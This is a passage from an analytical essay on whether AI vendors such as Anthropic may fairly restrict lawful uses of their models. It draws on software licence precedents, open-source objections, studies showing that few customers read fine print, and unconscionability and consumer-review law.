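Other developers have written serious ethical licences. Coraline Ada Ehmke published the Hippocratic License in 2019. Its first version barred individuals, companies and governments from using software to knowingly harm people in violation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The third version lets developers add modules that prohibit particular activities, including military work and mass surveillance. Civil Software Licenses, a similar project, aims to exclude the defence industry. These licences are meant to forbid conduct that the law may well allow, so they are much closer to Anthropic's two exceptions than anything in the iTunes terms is.

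The Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) applied the idea to AI models. In 2022 the research collaboration BigScience released its language model BLOOM under one such licence, and the image generator Stable Diffusion came out under another. Both licences let people use, modify and share the model but prohibit certain uses, such as exploiting children or spreading false information to harm others. Both also prohibit giving medical advice, which seems to reflect a judgement about what the model can safely do more than a moral objection. They rule out uses in law enforcement and asylum cases too, where the customer would nearly always be a government. Anyone who shares the model must pass on the same restrictions.

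No reported court decision seems to hold a customer to the use restrictions in the Hippocratic License or a RAIL licence. The precedents therefore show that licensors customarily write such limits, but not that they enforce them. They are also poor evidence that customers find limits on use acceptable, because hardly any of the customers wanted the forbidden use. A listener gives up nothing by agreeing not to use iTunes to build missiles, whereas the Department of War objected to Anthropic's limits because it wanted to make that choice itself.

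### Why open source rejects limits on fields of use

Some in the software world think such clauses should not exist. Most programmers use the Open Source Initiative's definition to decide whether a licence is open source. Its sixth rule, as set out in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)*, says a licence may not stop anyone from using a program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research, mainly so that commercial users are not shut out. The fifth rule bars discrimination against persons or groups, because the Initiative wants as many kinds of people as possible to contribute. A licence may remind users of export laws but may not make those laws part of its own terms. Apple's weapons clause would therefore fail the test, even though it requires little more than obeying the law.

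Restrictions can also remain in force after the reasons for them have gone. The University of California, Berkeley, once released an electronic design program under a licence that barred the South African police from using it. Few people would have objected during apartheid. After apartheid ended, the ban made little sense, but people who had built on the program still had to include it in the licences for their own versions.

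Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, bases his argument in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* on the fact that people disagree about ethics. The animal-rights group PETA proposed a licence that would forbid using software to cause pain to vertebrates, but Stallman supports medical experiments on animals. He would also reject a ban on military use, since he is not a pacifist and has encouraged armies to adopt free software. An operating system combines hundreds of components from different authors. Stallman argues that if each author banned uses they disapproved of, users would have to check many licences before starting any task, and most would switch to proprietary software.

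Stallman also thinks the restrictions would not work. He doubts that copyright can support them, much as the Ninth Circuit did when it refused to treat cheating at World of Warcraft as infringement. A licensor must also enforce its terms through the state, so a state that tortures people will ignore a licence that forbids torture. He points out that US courts have dismissed lawsuits by torture victims on secrecy grounds and expects they would dismiss a programmer's lawsuit too.

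The Open Source Initiative tells people who want to keep their programs from wrongdoers that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too." Civil Software Licenses disputes this and has coined the term "civil open source" for licences like its own.

None of this makes a proprietary vendor's limits illegitimate, because the definition governs who may use the label "open source", and Anthropic does not offer Claude as open source. Stallman's practical objections apply only in part. A company that hosts its own model can end the service without asking a court, so it depends on the state to enforce its limits much less than a programmer who has given away the code. But his worry about a patchwork of licences still applies, because companies now build AI into other products. TechNet's brief describes contractors who have used Claude to write code at every level of their systems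 and often cannot tell which lines came from it. A limit on one component can then affect products whose buyers have never read Anthropic's terms.

### Where AI models differ

Stallman objects on principle to restrictions on tools with many uses. He argues that nobody should accept a pen that comes with conditions on what its owner may write, even though people have used pens to order torture. The comparison suits a language model much better than it suits ProCD's telephone directory. Limits on a directory affect what a customer does with telephone numbers, while limits on a general-purpose model can affect almost any work that involves reading and writing. That breadth counts against the vendor because it gives one company a say in much of other people's work.

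An AI model's generality also gives the vendor a better reason for having terms. Stallman concedes that programmers may leave out features that lend themselves to uses they dislike. The maker of a general-purpose model cannot easily do this, because the ability to summarise a thousand customer complaints is also the ability to summarise a thousand private messages for surveillance. The maker can train the model to refuse, which is about as close as it can get to Stallman's method, or it can restrict the customer by contract. Apple did not face this problem with iTunes, which was of no use for making bombs.

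AI models are also harder to specify than ordinary software, which strengthens the case for restricting them. A conventional program has documentation that describes what it does, and customers can call any departure from it a bug. Nobody can write a complete description of how a large language model will respond, because its output depends on its training and on the wording of each request. A vendor that cannot predict its product's behavior has good grounds for keeping it away from tasks where a single error could kill someone.

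However, the customer faces the same uncertainty and may not know whether the model will refuse a task or whether the vendor will count a new project as surveillance. Officials told Axios (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026) that the military could not work if it had to litigate individual uses with Anthropic, before or after the fact. This is a reasonable complaint about vague terms, and some of Crockford's correspondents made a similar one when they asked how they could know whether their plans were evil. It is less persuasive against a clear term. A ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without a human is easier to apply than a ban on evil, although lawyers could still dispute what counts as "mass" surveillance.

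The advice to look elsewhere assumes that an alternative exists. Axios reported that Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems at the time of the dispute. In TechNet's brief, the associations describe the dispute as one about ordinary commercial terms, but they also argue that companies have built Claude too deeply into their systems to swap it for another product. They needed the second point to show how much damage the government had done to their members, but it weakens the first. The harder Claude is to replace, the less it resembles a boxed program that a dissatisfied buyer can return, and the more a private company's preferences start to work like public rules.

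The scarcity of substitutes should not be exaggerated, though. As Tillipman recounts, the department made agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies in 2025, and OpenAI announced a new deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The department's dependence on Claude in classified work was partly a result of its own choices. Scarcity would count most heavily against a vendor that tightened its terms after the customer had come to rely on the product, but here the customer was asking the vendor to lift restrictions.

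Vendors often know better than their customers what a product cannot do, and the software precedents support Anthropic most on this point. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not ready for fully autonomous weapons because it could not make judgements as people do, according to Tom's Hardware's *US judge sides with Anthropic*. Sun could have argued the same about using Java in reactors. A military customer might reply that it understands the mission and the alternatives better than any software company, and can test the model itself. Oracle has used terms that leave the decision to the customer. In the Java wording reproduced in Red Hat's *Policies and guidelines*, Oracle states that it has not developed the software for "inherently dangerous applications", but that customers who use it in one must supply their own fail-safes and backups.

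If a vendor warns customers about a use instead of prohibiting it, the risk shifts from the vendor to the customer. That is fair enough when the customer is the one who will suffer, but a weapon that picks the wrong target kills people who never agreed to the terms. This is a serious argument for an outright ban, though it rests more on ethics than on the vendor's technical expertise.

Anthropic's other exception concerns surveillance. Amodei worried that the government can buy Americans' personal information from data brokers and have AI assemble it into profiles without a warrant. Claude might be very good at this, so the exception has little to do with fitness, and the relevant precedent is the Hippocratic License rather than Java's nuclear clause. A customer who would trust Anthropic's engineers about reliability has no similar reason to defer to them about privacy law.

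The difference from ordinary software licensing that most weakens Anthropic's case is that its customer was a government. Salcedo (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*, quotes the Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, who wrote that the Pentagon "will not let any company dictate the terms regarding how we make ...". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, develops the point for the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks it cannot expect the benefits of building itself into military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but have no such power over Amodei. Thayer adds that a vendor able to withhold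 or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

ProCD's customers could not have made a similar argument. Still, a government buying software usually acts as a customer rather than a lawmaker, and according to Tillipman, what it may do with a product depends on how it buys and what it agrees to. "Veto" is also an overstatement. A vendor that withholds its model prevents the government from using that model, but the operation can go ahead if a substitute is available. Thayer's argument therefore depends heavily on the shortage of substitutes, and it should weaken as more companies supply the military.

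Public authority is also a reason for limits. A government can search, detain and kill people, and secrecy may keep its conduct out of court, as Stallman's torture cases suggest. Someone who distrusts those legal checks may want the contract to add another. Stallman would expect that check to fail because of the same secrecy, and a commentary from the University of Oxford concludes that contracts are no substitute for proper governance of military AI. That criticism applies whether the vendor or the Pentagon writes the contract.

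### Arms makers and their targets

The department's supporters can offer their own analogy, comparing Anthropic to a missile manufacturer. The manufacturer delivers the missiles, and officers decide how to use them under the laws of war and the orders of elected leaders. The manufacturer lacks the military intelligence, the legal responsibility and the public mandate to choose targets. If Claude is another piece of military equipment, Anthropic should have no more say over its use than the manufacturer has over its missiles.

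Arms makers do, however, state what their products are not rated to do. An aircraft's manual gives a maximum speed and load, and an air force that exceeds them can hardly blame the manufacturer if the aircraft fails. Amodei's claim about autonomous weapons is similar, since it is partly that Claude is not reliable enough for the task. But a rating resembles the mild version of the Java clause. A commander may knowingly overload the aircraft in an emergency, and the manual gives the manufacturer no right to forbid it. The comparison therefore supports a clear warning from Anthropic, and perhaps a refusal to vouch for the result, but a prohibition needs the further argument about people outside the contract. The comparison does not help justify the restriction on surveillance, because nobody was claiming that Claude would do surveillance badly.

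The arms-maker analogy has weaknesses. Missile companies build to military specifications for a handful of governments, while Anthropic sells a commercial product to the public and offered the department access to it. A missile also works after delivery without the manufacturer's help, whereas an AI vendor may have to maintain its model and keep supplying it. That makes the vendor more like a firm that provides analysts, which can agree in advance what its staff will work on. Arms sales also sometimes carry conditions. When the United States sells weapons to other countries, it restricts how they may use them and whom they may pass them to. The seller there is a government, so the example does not answer Thayer's point about accountability, but it shows that a sovereign buyer can accept limits on how it uses a weapon and remain sovereign.

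Ordinary software licences establish that an AI vendor may put limits on lawful uses, that a government may agree to them, and that offering such terms is not in itself an attack on public authority. They cannot establish that Anthropic's particular limits were wise, or fair to a customer with few alternatives, because hardly anyone had reason to contest the older clauses. They also give a vendor no right to keep a customer. Judge Rita Lin's *Anthropic v. DoW Summary Judgment Order* (2026) went in Anthropic's favour, but it describes the department as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Crockford had similarly told Koch that people who cannot tolerate a licence should not use the software.

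## Does publishing a restriction mean that the customer has agreed to it?

The advice to avoid a product if you dislike its terms is useful only if you know the terms. Publishing them gives customers the chance to find out, and courts usually hold customers who click "I agree" to the terms even if they haven't read them. Whether those customers have agreed in any fuller sense depends on whether they read the terms.

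There is a good case for publishing restrictions whether or not doing so means that customers have agreed to them. It lets buyers compare terms before paying. Customers of Meta's API, for instance, can decide whether the discounted tier is worth what Meta may do with their prompts. Publication also helps critics, and Klyman could compare 30 developers' prohibitions only because the developers had published them.

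Vendors may also start to compete on their terms. *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (Schwartz and Wilde, 1979) gives the example of car warranties. In the late 1950s the standard warranty was in obscure legal language and small print. During the 1960s manufacturers began to compete on what their warranties covered, without a regulator telling them what to offer. Meta's decision to let developers train other models on Llama's outputs may be a similar case, since a developer choosing a model has reason to check that rule.

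The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics that drafts model rules, relied on disclosure in its 2009 principles for software contracts. According to *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2011), a vendor that posts its licence before the sale and makes online buyers click "I agree" beside the text can expect courts to enforce it, unless a term is unconscionable or against public policy. The drafters thought market pressure on software vendors was too weak, and hoped that easier access would create more informed buyers and help watchdog groups publicise bad terms. They preferred this to dictating what licences should say. They also argued that an opportunity to read respects the customer's autonomy even if most customers ignore it.

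### How a few readers could protect everyone

Defenders of disclosure know that most customers will not read the terms, but argue that most don't have to. Schwartz and Wilde set out this informed-minority argument. A firm that sells to the mass market cannot cheaply tell careful shoppers from careless ones, and would find it expensive to write a different contract for each group, so it offers everyone the same deal. If enough careful shoppers would reject a bad deal, the firm has to offer everyone a good one. On this view, a regulator should ask whether the market has enough careful shoppers, rather than whether the typical consumer is well informed.

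Schwartz and Wilde illustrated this with the price of electric clothes dryers. Suppose that supplying one more dryer costs a shop $200, that the competitive price is $400, and that no customer will pay more than $500. A shop that raises its price to $500 makes $300 on each sale instead of $200, but loses everyone who compares prices. It gains only if it keeps more than two thirds of its customers. If at least a third of them visit a second shop, the price should stay at $400, and the rest get that price without comparing. In one survey Schwartz and Wilde cite, 35% of people buying major appliances had visited two or more shops.

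A similar calculation works for contract terms. Suppose a vendor makes a margin of *m* on each sale and could add a term that earns it a further *g*, such as permission to sell customers' data. A share *r* of buyers would read the term and go elsewhere because of it. Without the term, the vendor earns *m* from every buyer. With the term, it earns *m* + *g*, but only from the share of buyers who stay, which is 1 − *r*. The term pays when

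(1 − *r*)(*m* + *g*) > *m*, or equivalently *r* < *g*/(*m* + *g*).

If the margin is $10 and the term earns another $1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. For 1,000 buyers, the vendor would make $10,000 without the term.

| Buyers who read the term and leave | Profit with the term | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10,978 | $978 more |
| 50 | $10,450 | $450 more |
| 90 | $10,010 | $10 more |
| 100 | $9,900 | $100 less |

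Ninety-one buyers who read the term and would leave over it can therefore protect the other 909. More are needed when the term is worth more to the vendor. If it earned $5 a sale instead of $1, a third of buyers would have to leave before the vendor lost money on it.

The calculation assumes that the vendor must offer readers and non-readers the same contract, that readers understand the term, and that they can switch to a rival with a better one. It also leaves out publicity. A journalist who writes about the term may drive away thousands of people who never read it, so a vendor with a reputation to protect may behave well even if *r* is tiny.

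Schwartz and Wilde were cautious about applying their argument to terms. Comparing contracts takes more effort than comparing prices, so a shopper who checks every price in town may skip the small print. They suggested a test for markets where firms compete on price but nearly all use the same term and put it in obscure small print. If more than about a third of the comparison shoppers in such a market ignore terms, a regulator should presume that firms are exploiting customers' ignorance.

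The argument also requires readers to want roughly what non-readers want. Schwartz and Wilde saw no reason to think that the two groups differed much. That is plausible for warranties but a poor assumption for many restrictions on use. Most of Anthropic's customers have no wish to design weapons. They could read the ban carefully and stay, and their reading would not help the one customer that does want to design weapons, or a company hoping to train a rival model. An informed minority can protect ordinary customers from terms that almost everyone would dislike, but a customer with unusual needs cannot rely on that protection.

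### How many customers read

In the ProCD case, the Seventh Circuit relied on something like the informed-minority argument when it left consumer protection to competition among vendors. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tested the argument in the same industry in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*. They used web browsing records to follow 48,154 monthly visitors to the sites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 software shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

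An earlier version of the study, Bakos and colleagues (2009), used January 2007 data from a panel of American households that let a research company record every page they visited. The researchers left out companies that made buyers accept the licence at the checkout, because they wanted to know who would choose to look at it. They counted anyone who kept a licence page open for at least one second as a reader. Shoppers opened a licence during only six of the 3,534 monthly visits that reached a checkout, or 0.17%. Across all visits to companies selling software, the median reader spent 29 seconds on the licence, while the average licence would have taken eight to ten minutes to read at a normal speed.

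In the worked example, if two buyers in 1,000 read the term and leave, the vendor still keeps $978 of the $1,000 that the term could earn. So few readers could deter the vendor only from including a term worth no more than about two cents a sale. Bakos and colleagues did a similar calculation with real prices. They estimated that maintenance and support, one of the more valuable promises in a software licence, costs a vendor around 20% of the product's price. For informed buyers alone to make that promise worth offering, about a fifth of shoppers would have had to read the terms, roughly 200 times as many as the researchers observed.

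The shoppers might have learned about the terms elsewhere, so the authors also checked visits to 25 popular sites that review products or cover technology and consumer issues. In 148,552 browsing sessions, three people looked at anything about licence terms. Two of them had downloaded a program that analyses licences, and the third had followed a reference to a mock one.

These results weaken the informed-minority argument considerably, at least for software bought online, but they don't show that the terms were bad. Bakos and colleagues acknowledge that fear of lawsuits or a damaged reputation may also restrain vendors. Marotta-Wurgler reports that, among 515 software retailers, those that showed their terms only after payment had terms no more one-sided than the rest. If vendors were using late disclosure to hide harsh terms, the terms shown after payment should have been more one-sided.

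Putting the terms in front of buyers, as the American Law Institute recommended, barely increased readership when Marotta-Wurgler tested it. She used the same browsing records, covering 47,399 households and 81 software retailers, to compare companies whose buyers had to click "I agree" next to a link to the licence with companies that only posted it somewhere on the site. Three of the 205 buyers who had to click opened the licence, or about 1.5%, compared with four of the 2,786 buyers at the other companies. Averaged over six ways of defining a shopping visit, the more prominent method raised readership by 0.36 percentage points, or one extra reader for every 278 shoppers. Three readers are too few for a precise estimate, but even the top of her margin of error, 3%, is well below the 9% in the worked example.

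Three other companies displayed the full text in a box on the checkout page, the method the Institute preferred. The median shopper spent 65 seconds on that page while also filling in personal and payment details. Marotta-Wurgler concluded that difficulty of access was not what kept people from reading the terms. People expect little benefit from reading a long document about a cheap product, and making it easier to reach hardly changes that.

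The informed-minority argument also depends on readers acting on what they learn. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that people who read a licence were equally likely to buy the product however one-sided the licence was. If so, the share of shoppers who read the licence and leave is even smaller than the share who read it. But the study had so few readers that a modest effect would be hard to detect.

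In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms allowed it to share users' data with employers and the National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Sovern reports in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network* that the participants were 543 undergraduates in a communications class. They spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms, and 93% accepted them. Those who declined had read for 90 seconds longer. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 98% missed the planted clauses.

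Older adults do this too. *Older Adults and 'The Biggest Lie on the Internet'* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) reports a later experiment in which 83% of 500 people aged 50 and over accepted terms that obliged them to provide a body part. Nobody in either experiment depended on the service for a living, and people who did might have read more carefully. Still, it would be hard to argue that the students meaningfully consented to give up their children, even though they could all have read the clause.

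None of these experiments involved an AI company, but signing up for a chatbot is much like signing up for NameDrop, so there is little reason to expect customers to read the terms more carefully. They may learn the rules in other ways, however. Schwartz and Wilde point out that people who buy milk every week soon discover which brand they like, so the market works almost as if they had known before their first purchase. Likewise, a chatbot subscriber who keeps running into refusals learns what the vendor has blocked and can cancel next month. This works only for technical restrictions, because someone who breaks a purely contractual ban may notice nothing until the vendor closes the account.

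### Feeling bound by terms nobody read

Wilkinson-Ryan (2017), in *The Perverse Consequences of Disclosing Standard Terms*, found that unread terms can do harm even before a dispute reaches court. Disclosing a harsh term at the start did not change what people chose, but when the term later caused trouble, the disclosure led them to assume that it was enforceable. She obtained the same results with a sample from the general population. Wilkinson-Ryan argues that the mere presence of fine print discourages people from making reasonable challenges to unfair deals.

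The effect persists even when the seller has lied. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2020) reports four studies in which a seller made a false promise and the customer signed an unread contract that contradicted it. In a real case, the marketing company Vertrue sold buying-club memberships by telephone as "risk-free" and charged people's cards unless they cancelled in time, with the details in the small print. It did this for over two decades before an Iowa court ordered it to pay nearly $30 million.

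Lay people in the first study tended to believe that the customer had consented and that a court would enforce the contract as written, but people with legal training did not. In the second study, the small print made people less inclined to sue, complain to the company or post a bad review. In the third, whether the seller had lied made little difference to people's views on enforcement. In the fourth, telling people that the law protects consumers against deception changed their views but did not entirely remove the belief that the written contract settles the matter. According to Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, people also tend to blame themselves for not having read the contract.

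These findings weaken another defence of one-sided terms. Some scholars argue that these contracts are less harsh than they look, because vendors write them to deal with the worst customers and treat reasonable complaints generously. But customers who think they have no case will not complain, so the vendor never has to be generous to them.

AI companies' terms could have the same effect. The JSHint maintainers felt bound by Crockford's clause even though they doubted that anyone could enforce it. If Henderson and Lemley are right, some restrictions on AI models are also legally weaker than they look, and an ordinary customer is unlikely to know which ones. Account holders appealed only about one in 30 of the bans Anthropic reported for the second half of 2024. This is poor evidence that the rest accepted the rules, because many were probably spammers who knew why they had lost access, and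 others may have assumed that a published rule left them nothing to argue about.

The law can hold people to unread terms without pretending that they read them. Bakos and colleagues explain that the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn described customers as giving "blanket assent" to the reasonable terms in a form. This is a sensible account of what people do when they click. They want the service, know it comes with rules, and trust the rules to be roughly what one would expect. Somebody who joins a chatbot service on this basis has agreed to a ban on planning bomb attacks, even if they never saw that rule. The click is much weaker evidence that they agreed to a surprising term.

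Ayres and Schwartz (2014), in *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, build on that difference. Schwartz had helped develop the informed-minority argument 35 years earlier, but he and Ayres reject the ideal of a customer who reads everything as unworkable. Under their proposal, a seller could enforce a term that is worse than consumers expect only by disclosing it in a warning box with a standard border. The seller would have to keep expected terms out of the box and list the unexpected ones in order of their importance to consumers. If the same rule applied to AI services, a ban on fraud could stay in the long policy. A rule against using a model's answers to rank a competing model's answers might need to go in the box, because many honest customers could break it unknowingly.

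### Customers with lawyers

In all these experiments, individuals faced a document they could not change. A person buying a $50 program has little reason to spend ten minutes reading the licence, because the vendor will not alter it and the clauses will probably never matter. It would be strange for a government department or a large company negotiating a contract worth millions of dollars not to read the terms, because a week of a lawyer's time costs very little by comparison and the lawyer can ask for changes.

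The consumer researchers mostly recognise this limit. Schwartz and Wilde caution against applying their analysis to individualised transactions, in which the seller gets to know the buyer and the two bargain. They add that many firms employ specialists to shop around, so a regulator can worry less about business markets. The American Law Institute's drafters also expected business users to be more likely to read what a vendor disclosed.

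The calculation about readers changes when there is only one buyer. That buyer either notices the term or misses it, so *r* is either one or zero. If it notices and refuses, the vendor loses the whole margin on the contract unless it drops the term or offers something in return, such as a lower price. But a single buyer also has no other customers to protect it. A mass-market vendor has to give everyone the deal that its careful customers insist on, whereas a vendor negotiating with one buyer can find out how badly that buyer needs the product and ask for more.

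The findings about judgement do not transfer easily to a negotiating team either. The legally trained people in Furth-Matzkin and Sommers's first study did not share the lay belief that a deceived customer is bound by the contract. A negotiating team's lawyers should know that some terms are unenforceable and others are open to argument. Embarrassment is also unlikely to stop them from complaining.

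Drafts exchanged between lawyers can also be evidence of agreement. Suppose a buyer's lawyers strike out a ban on surveillance, the vendor puts it back with a narrower definition, and the buyer signs after winning a longer contract. The correspondence shows that the buyer knew about the ban, objected to it and got something in return for accepting it. We can then explain why the ban binds without relying on the idea of blanket assent. The buyer would also find it very hard to claim later that the vendor hid the term.

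The same reasoning makes publication less important. A consumer gets no contract other than the published policy, but for an organisation that negotiates, the policy is closer to an opening offer. Anthropic may adjust its restrictions for government customers, so a department that reads the policy on Anthropic's website learns what terms the company would like but has not yet agreed to them. A buyer can also accept an exclusion in one contract and refuse it in the next. The Department of War demanded the removal of Anthropic's two exclusions, so it could hardly claim they were hidden, but knowing about them did not commit it to accepting them again.

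Many business customers fall between the NameDrop students and a government department. A two-person start-up that clicks through an API agreement has no procurement office and may read no more than a consumer would, though it has far more to lose if the vendor closes its account. In a large organisation, the people who use a model are seldom those who negotiated for it. The organisation has still consented, because it chose representatives to read and sign on its behalf, but it has to pass the restrictions on to its staff if it wants to keep its promise.

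Drafts are better evidence of what each side knew than of how free it was to refuse. A buyer with good lawyers but only one possible supplier may understand a term fully, object to it in writing and still sign.

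## What besides disclosure makes a restriction fair?

Few vendors have disclosed a restriction as prominently as Network Associates, the company behind McAfee antivirus software. In the late 1990s it put a short set of rules on many of its disks and on its download page. One was that "the customer will not publish reviews of this product without prior consent". Another prohibited disclosing the results of benchmark tests, which measure a program's performance, without the company's written approval.

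In July 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion compared six firewalls, including Gauntlet, made by Network Associates. According to FindLaw's copy of the judgment, *People v. Network Associates, Inc*, the magazine seems to have asked for permission, been refused and gone ahead anyway. Gauntlet did badly, and the company protested, quoting its rules. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the company, and in January 2003 Judge Marilyn Shafer barred it from selling software with that wording.

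Shafer ruled on a narrower ground than the result suggests: the wording on the disk was deceptive, whether or not it had fooled anyone. It directed customers to read the licence agreement and then listed the bans as "other rules and regulations". The licence contained no such bans, and one of its clauses made it the entire agreement between the parties. A customer who read both could reasonably conclude that some outside authority prohibited reviews. Shafer also treated the ban as unenforceable but did not explain why, as Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* points out.

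Suppose Network Associates had put the ban in the licence itself, in large plain type. There would have been no deception, but the company could still have kept bad reviews from people deciding which firewall to buy. Disclosure alone therefore cannot make a restriction fair. Contract law, consumer statutes and scholars' criticism of standard forms suggest six further conditions:

- The customer has a real alternative to the term, and not merely to the product.
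- The vendor has a reason connected with the product or the harm it can do.
- The customer can tell what the term covers.
- The term stays as it was, or the customer gets notice of changes and a practical way out.
- The vendor enforces the term evenly and lets customers contest its decisions.
- The term does not impose unfair costs on people outside the contract.

No statute contains this list, and some of the conditions matter more than others. A monopolist's ban on fraud is fair even if customers have no other vendor, but having other vendors to choose from does little to excuse a pointless ban that harms third parties.

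### The legal tests

American courts consider both procedural and substantive unconscionability when deciding whether a term is unconscionable. Procedural unconscionability concerns how the customer came to agree. It covers surprise, as when a vendor buries a term in small print, and oppression, when the customer has no real chance to negotiate or refuse. Substantive unconscionability concerns whether the term itself is unreasonably one-sided. Courts usually require some of each, and many will accept less of one when there is a lot of the other. Disclosure removes the surprise, but it does not give the customer more choice or make the term less harsh.

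Businesses can sometimes use the doctrine too. In *A & M Produce Co. v. FMC Corp.* (1982), a California appeals court refused to enforce a manufacturer's warranty disclaimer against a farming company that had bought tomato-sorting equipment. But judges generally expect companies to look after themselves, and a large buyer with its own lawyers would find it hard to show surprise or oppression.

The European Union's *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993) is more specific. Under it, a standard term in a consumer contract is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract does if it can work without that term. According to the recitals, courts judging good faith should consider the parties' bargaining strength and whether the consumer had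 an inducement to agree. A discount could be an inducement, so the lower price of ProCD's consumer edition would have counted in favour of its terms.

An annex lists terms that may be unfair. It includes terms that the consumer had no real opportunity to learn about before the contract, which is a failure of disclosure. It also includes terms that let the seller change the contract or the product without a valid reason stated in the contract, or that give the seller the exclusive right to interpret the contract. These can be unfair even when the seller states them openly. Consumer organisations can challenge standard terms before courts or regulators, so the protection does not depend on any customer having read them.

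Plain wording still matters a good deal, because courts cannot review the main subject matter of the contract, or whether the price is adequate, if the seller has expressed those terms in plain, intelligible language. A vendor could argue that "non-commercial use only" defines what it is selling, much as the Seventh Circuit treated ProCD's limit as a feature of the product. The argument is plausible for a limit that determines the edition and the price, but less so for one prohibition among dozens in a usage policy.

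The Directive protects only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade, business or profession, so it does not cover a freelance translator who uses a chatbot for work. National law can go further, and German courts also review standard terms between businesses. Lehmann and Ungerer, in *Save the 'Mittelstand'*, find that these courts tend to favour small and medium-sized firms over bigger ones. They consider this questionable because compensating for imbalances of power is a task for other areas of law, such as competition law. On their view, a start-up that objects to its AI vendor's terms should complain to a competition authority if the real problem is the vendor's power.

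### The dispute over standard forms

In *Contracts of Adhesion* (1943), the legal scholar Friedrich Kessler made the classic case against standard-form contracts. He accepted that they make mass distribution cheaper and may lower prices for customers. But customers who need the goods often cannot shop around for better terms, because the seller has a monopoly or its competitors all use the same clauses. Freedom of contract then lets powerful companies make rules for everyone else, much as a legislature does. *Unconscionability and Standardized Contracts* similarly calls such forms "unchecked commercial legislation".

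Kessler's point about competitors explains why the first condition on the list concerns the term as well as the product. Network World Fusion had six firewalls to compare, so buyers could easily have avoided Gauntlet. But Network Associates told the court that the industry accepted bans on publishing benchmarks, and produced other companies' licences with similar language. If that was true, a buyer who switched firewalls might still have faced a similar ban.

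Radin (2012), in *Boilerplate*, asks three questions about a standard term: what kind of right it affects, how good the customer's consent was, and how widely companies use it. Wide use matters because one shop that makes its customers give up the right to sue leaves the courts open to nearly everybody, but if every shop does it, companies have in effect repealed a right that a legislature granted. Radin thinks this harms democracy as well as the individual customer.

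Ben-Shahar (2014), in *Regulation Through Boilerplate*, defends freedom of contract against Radin, whose model of a real agreement is Sally buying John's bicycle for $120. Ben-Shahar argues that Sally understands her contract no better than a software buyer does. If a wheel falls off, the law of implied warranties determines who pays, and a leading treatise takes 325 pages to explain product warranties. A printed form replaces that law with shorter and often clearer terms. Ben-Shahar also thinks that consumers care about what they get and what it costs, not who wrote the terms, and that standard forms keep prices down and let companies concentrate on features people want.

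According to Ben-Shahar, Radin would invalidate boilerplate altogether and let customers sue over the deliberate removal of their basic rights. Radin objects in *What Boilerplate Said* (2014) that he mistook a strong version of autonomy for the focus of her book, which she meant to gather a broad range of ideas for improving the law.

Ben-Shahar's argument is persuasive for a term such as a short warranty, because the buyer who bears the risk also pays the lower price. It is less persuasive for limits on use. If a sales contract has no warranty terms, the law supplies its own, so a printed warranty clause replaces one set of rules with another. If a software contract has no terms about use, the customer can generally use the product in any lawful way. A usage policy therefore takes away some of the customer's freedom without replacing it, and the vendor needs a reason for that. The argument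 is weakest for a ban on reviews, because much of the harm falls on people who have not bought the product and get no discount.

### Bans on reviews and benchmarks

*N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (FindLaw, 2003), by the lawyers Raysman, Brown and Crowell, explains that vendors justified requiring consent for reviews as a way to ensure that reviewers tested the latest version and to stop competitors from spreading misleading results. Both are real risks. After the attorney general began investigating, Network Associates adopted a notice for its new products that only asked testers to check with the company that they had the right version. This dealt with outdated tests without letting the company block a review. The original ban went much further than its stated purpose required, and an obvious explanation is that bad reviews reduce sales.

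Similar clauses were common in database licences, and the Princeton post calls them a major obstacle to research. Several academics had considered challenging them, but none had.

A 2002 amendment to the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, a model state law for software contracts, provided a partial remedy. It made terms unenforceable if they stopped end users from lawfully discussing generally available software in public. At the time of the ruling, only Maryland and Virginia had adopted the model law, and critics doubted that a magazine reviewer would count as an end user.

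The U.S. Congress' *Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016* (2016) went further. It voids any provision in a form contract that prohibits or penalises a customer's review or "performance assessment" of goods or services, however openly the company discloses it. Offering such a contract is itself illegal, so a company could no longer defend itself as Network Associates did, by saying that it had never enforced the clause. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can sue.

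The Act covers only contracts imposed on an individual who had no meaningful opportunity to negotiate, so a database licence that a company's lawyers negotiated is probably outside it. It protects what customers publish about a product, but does not clearly give them a right to run a test that the contract forbids. This second limit is more serious for people who study AI safety.

### Researchers who need permission

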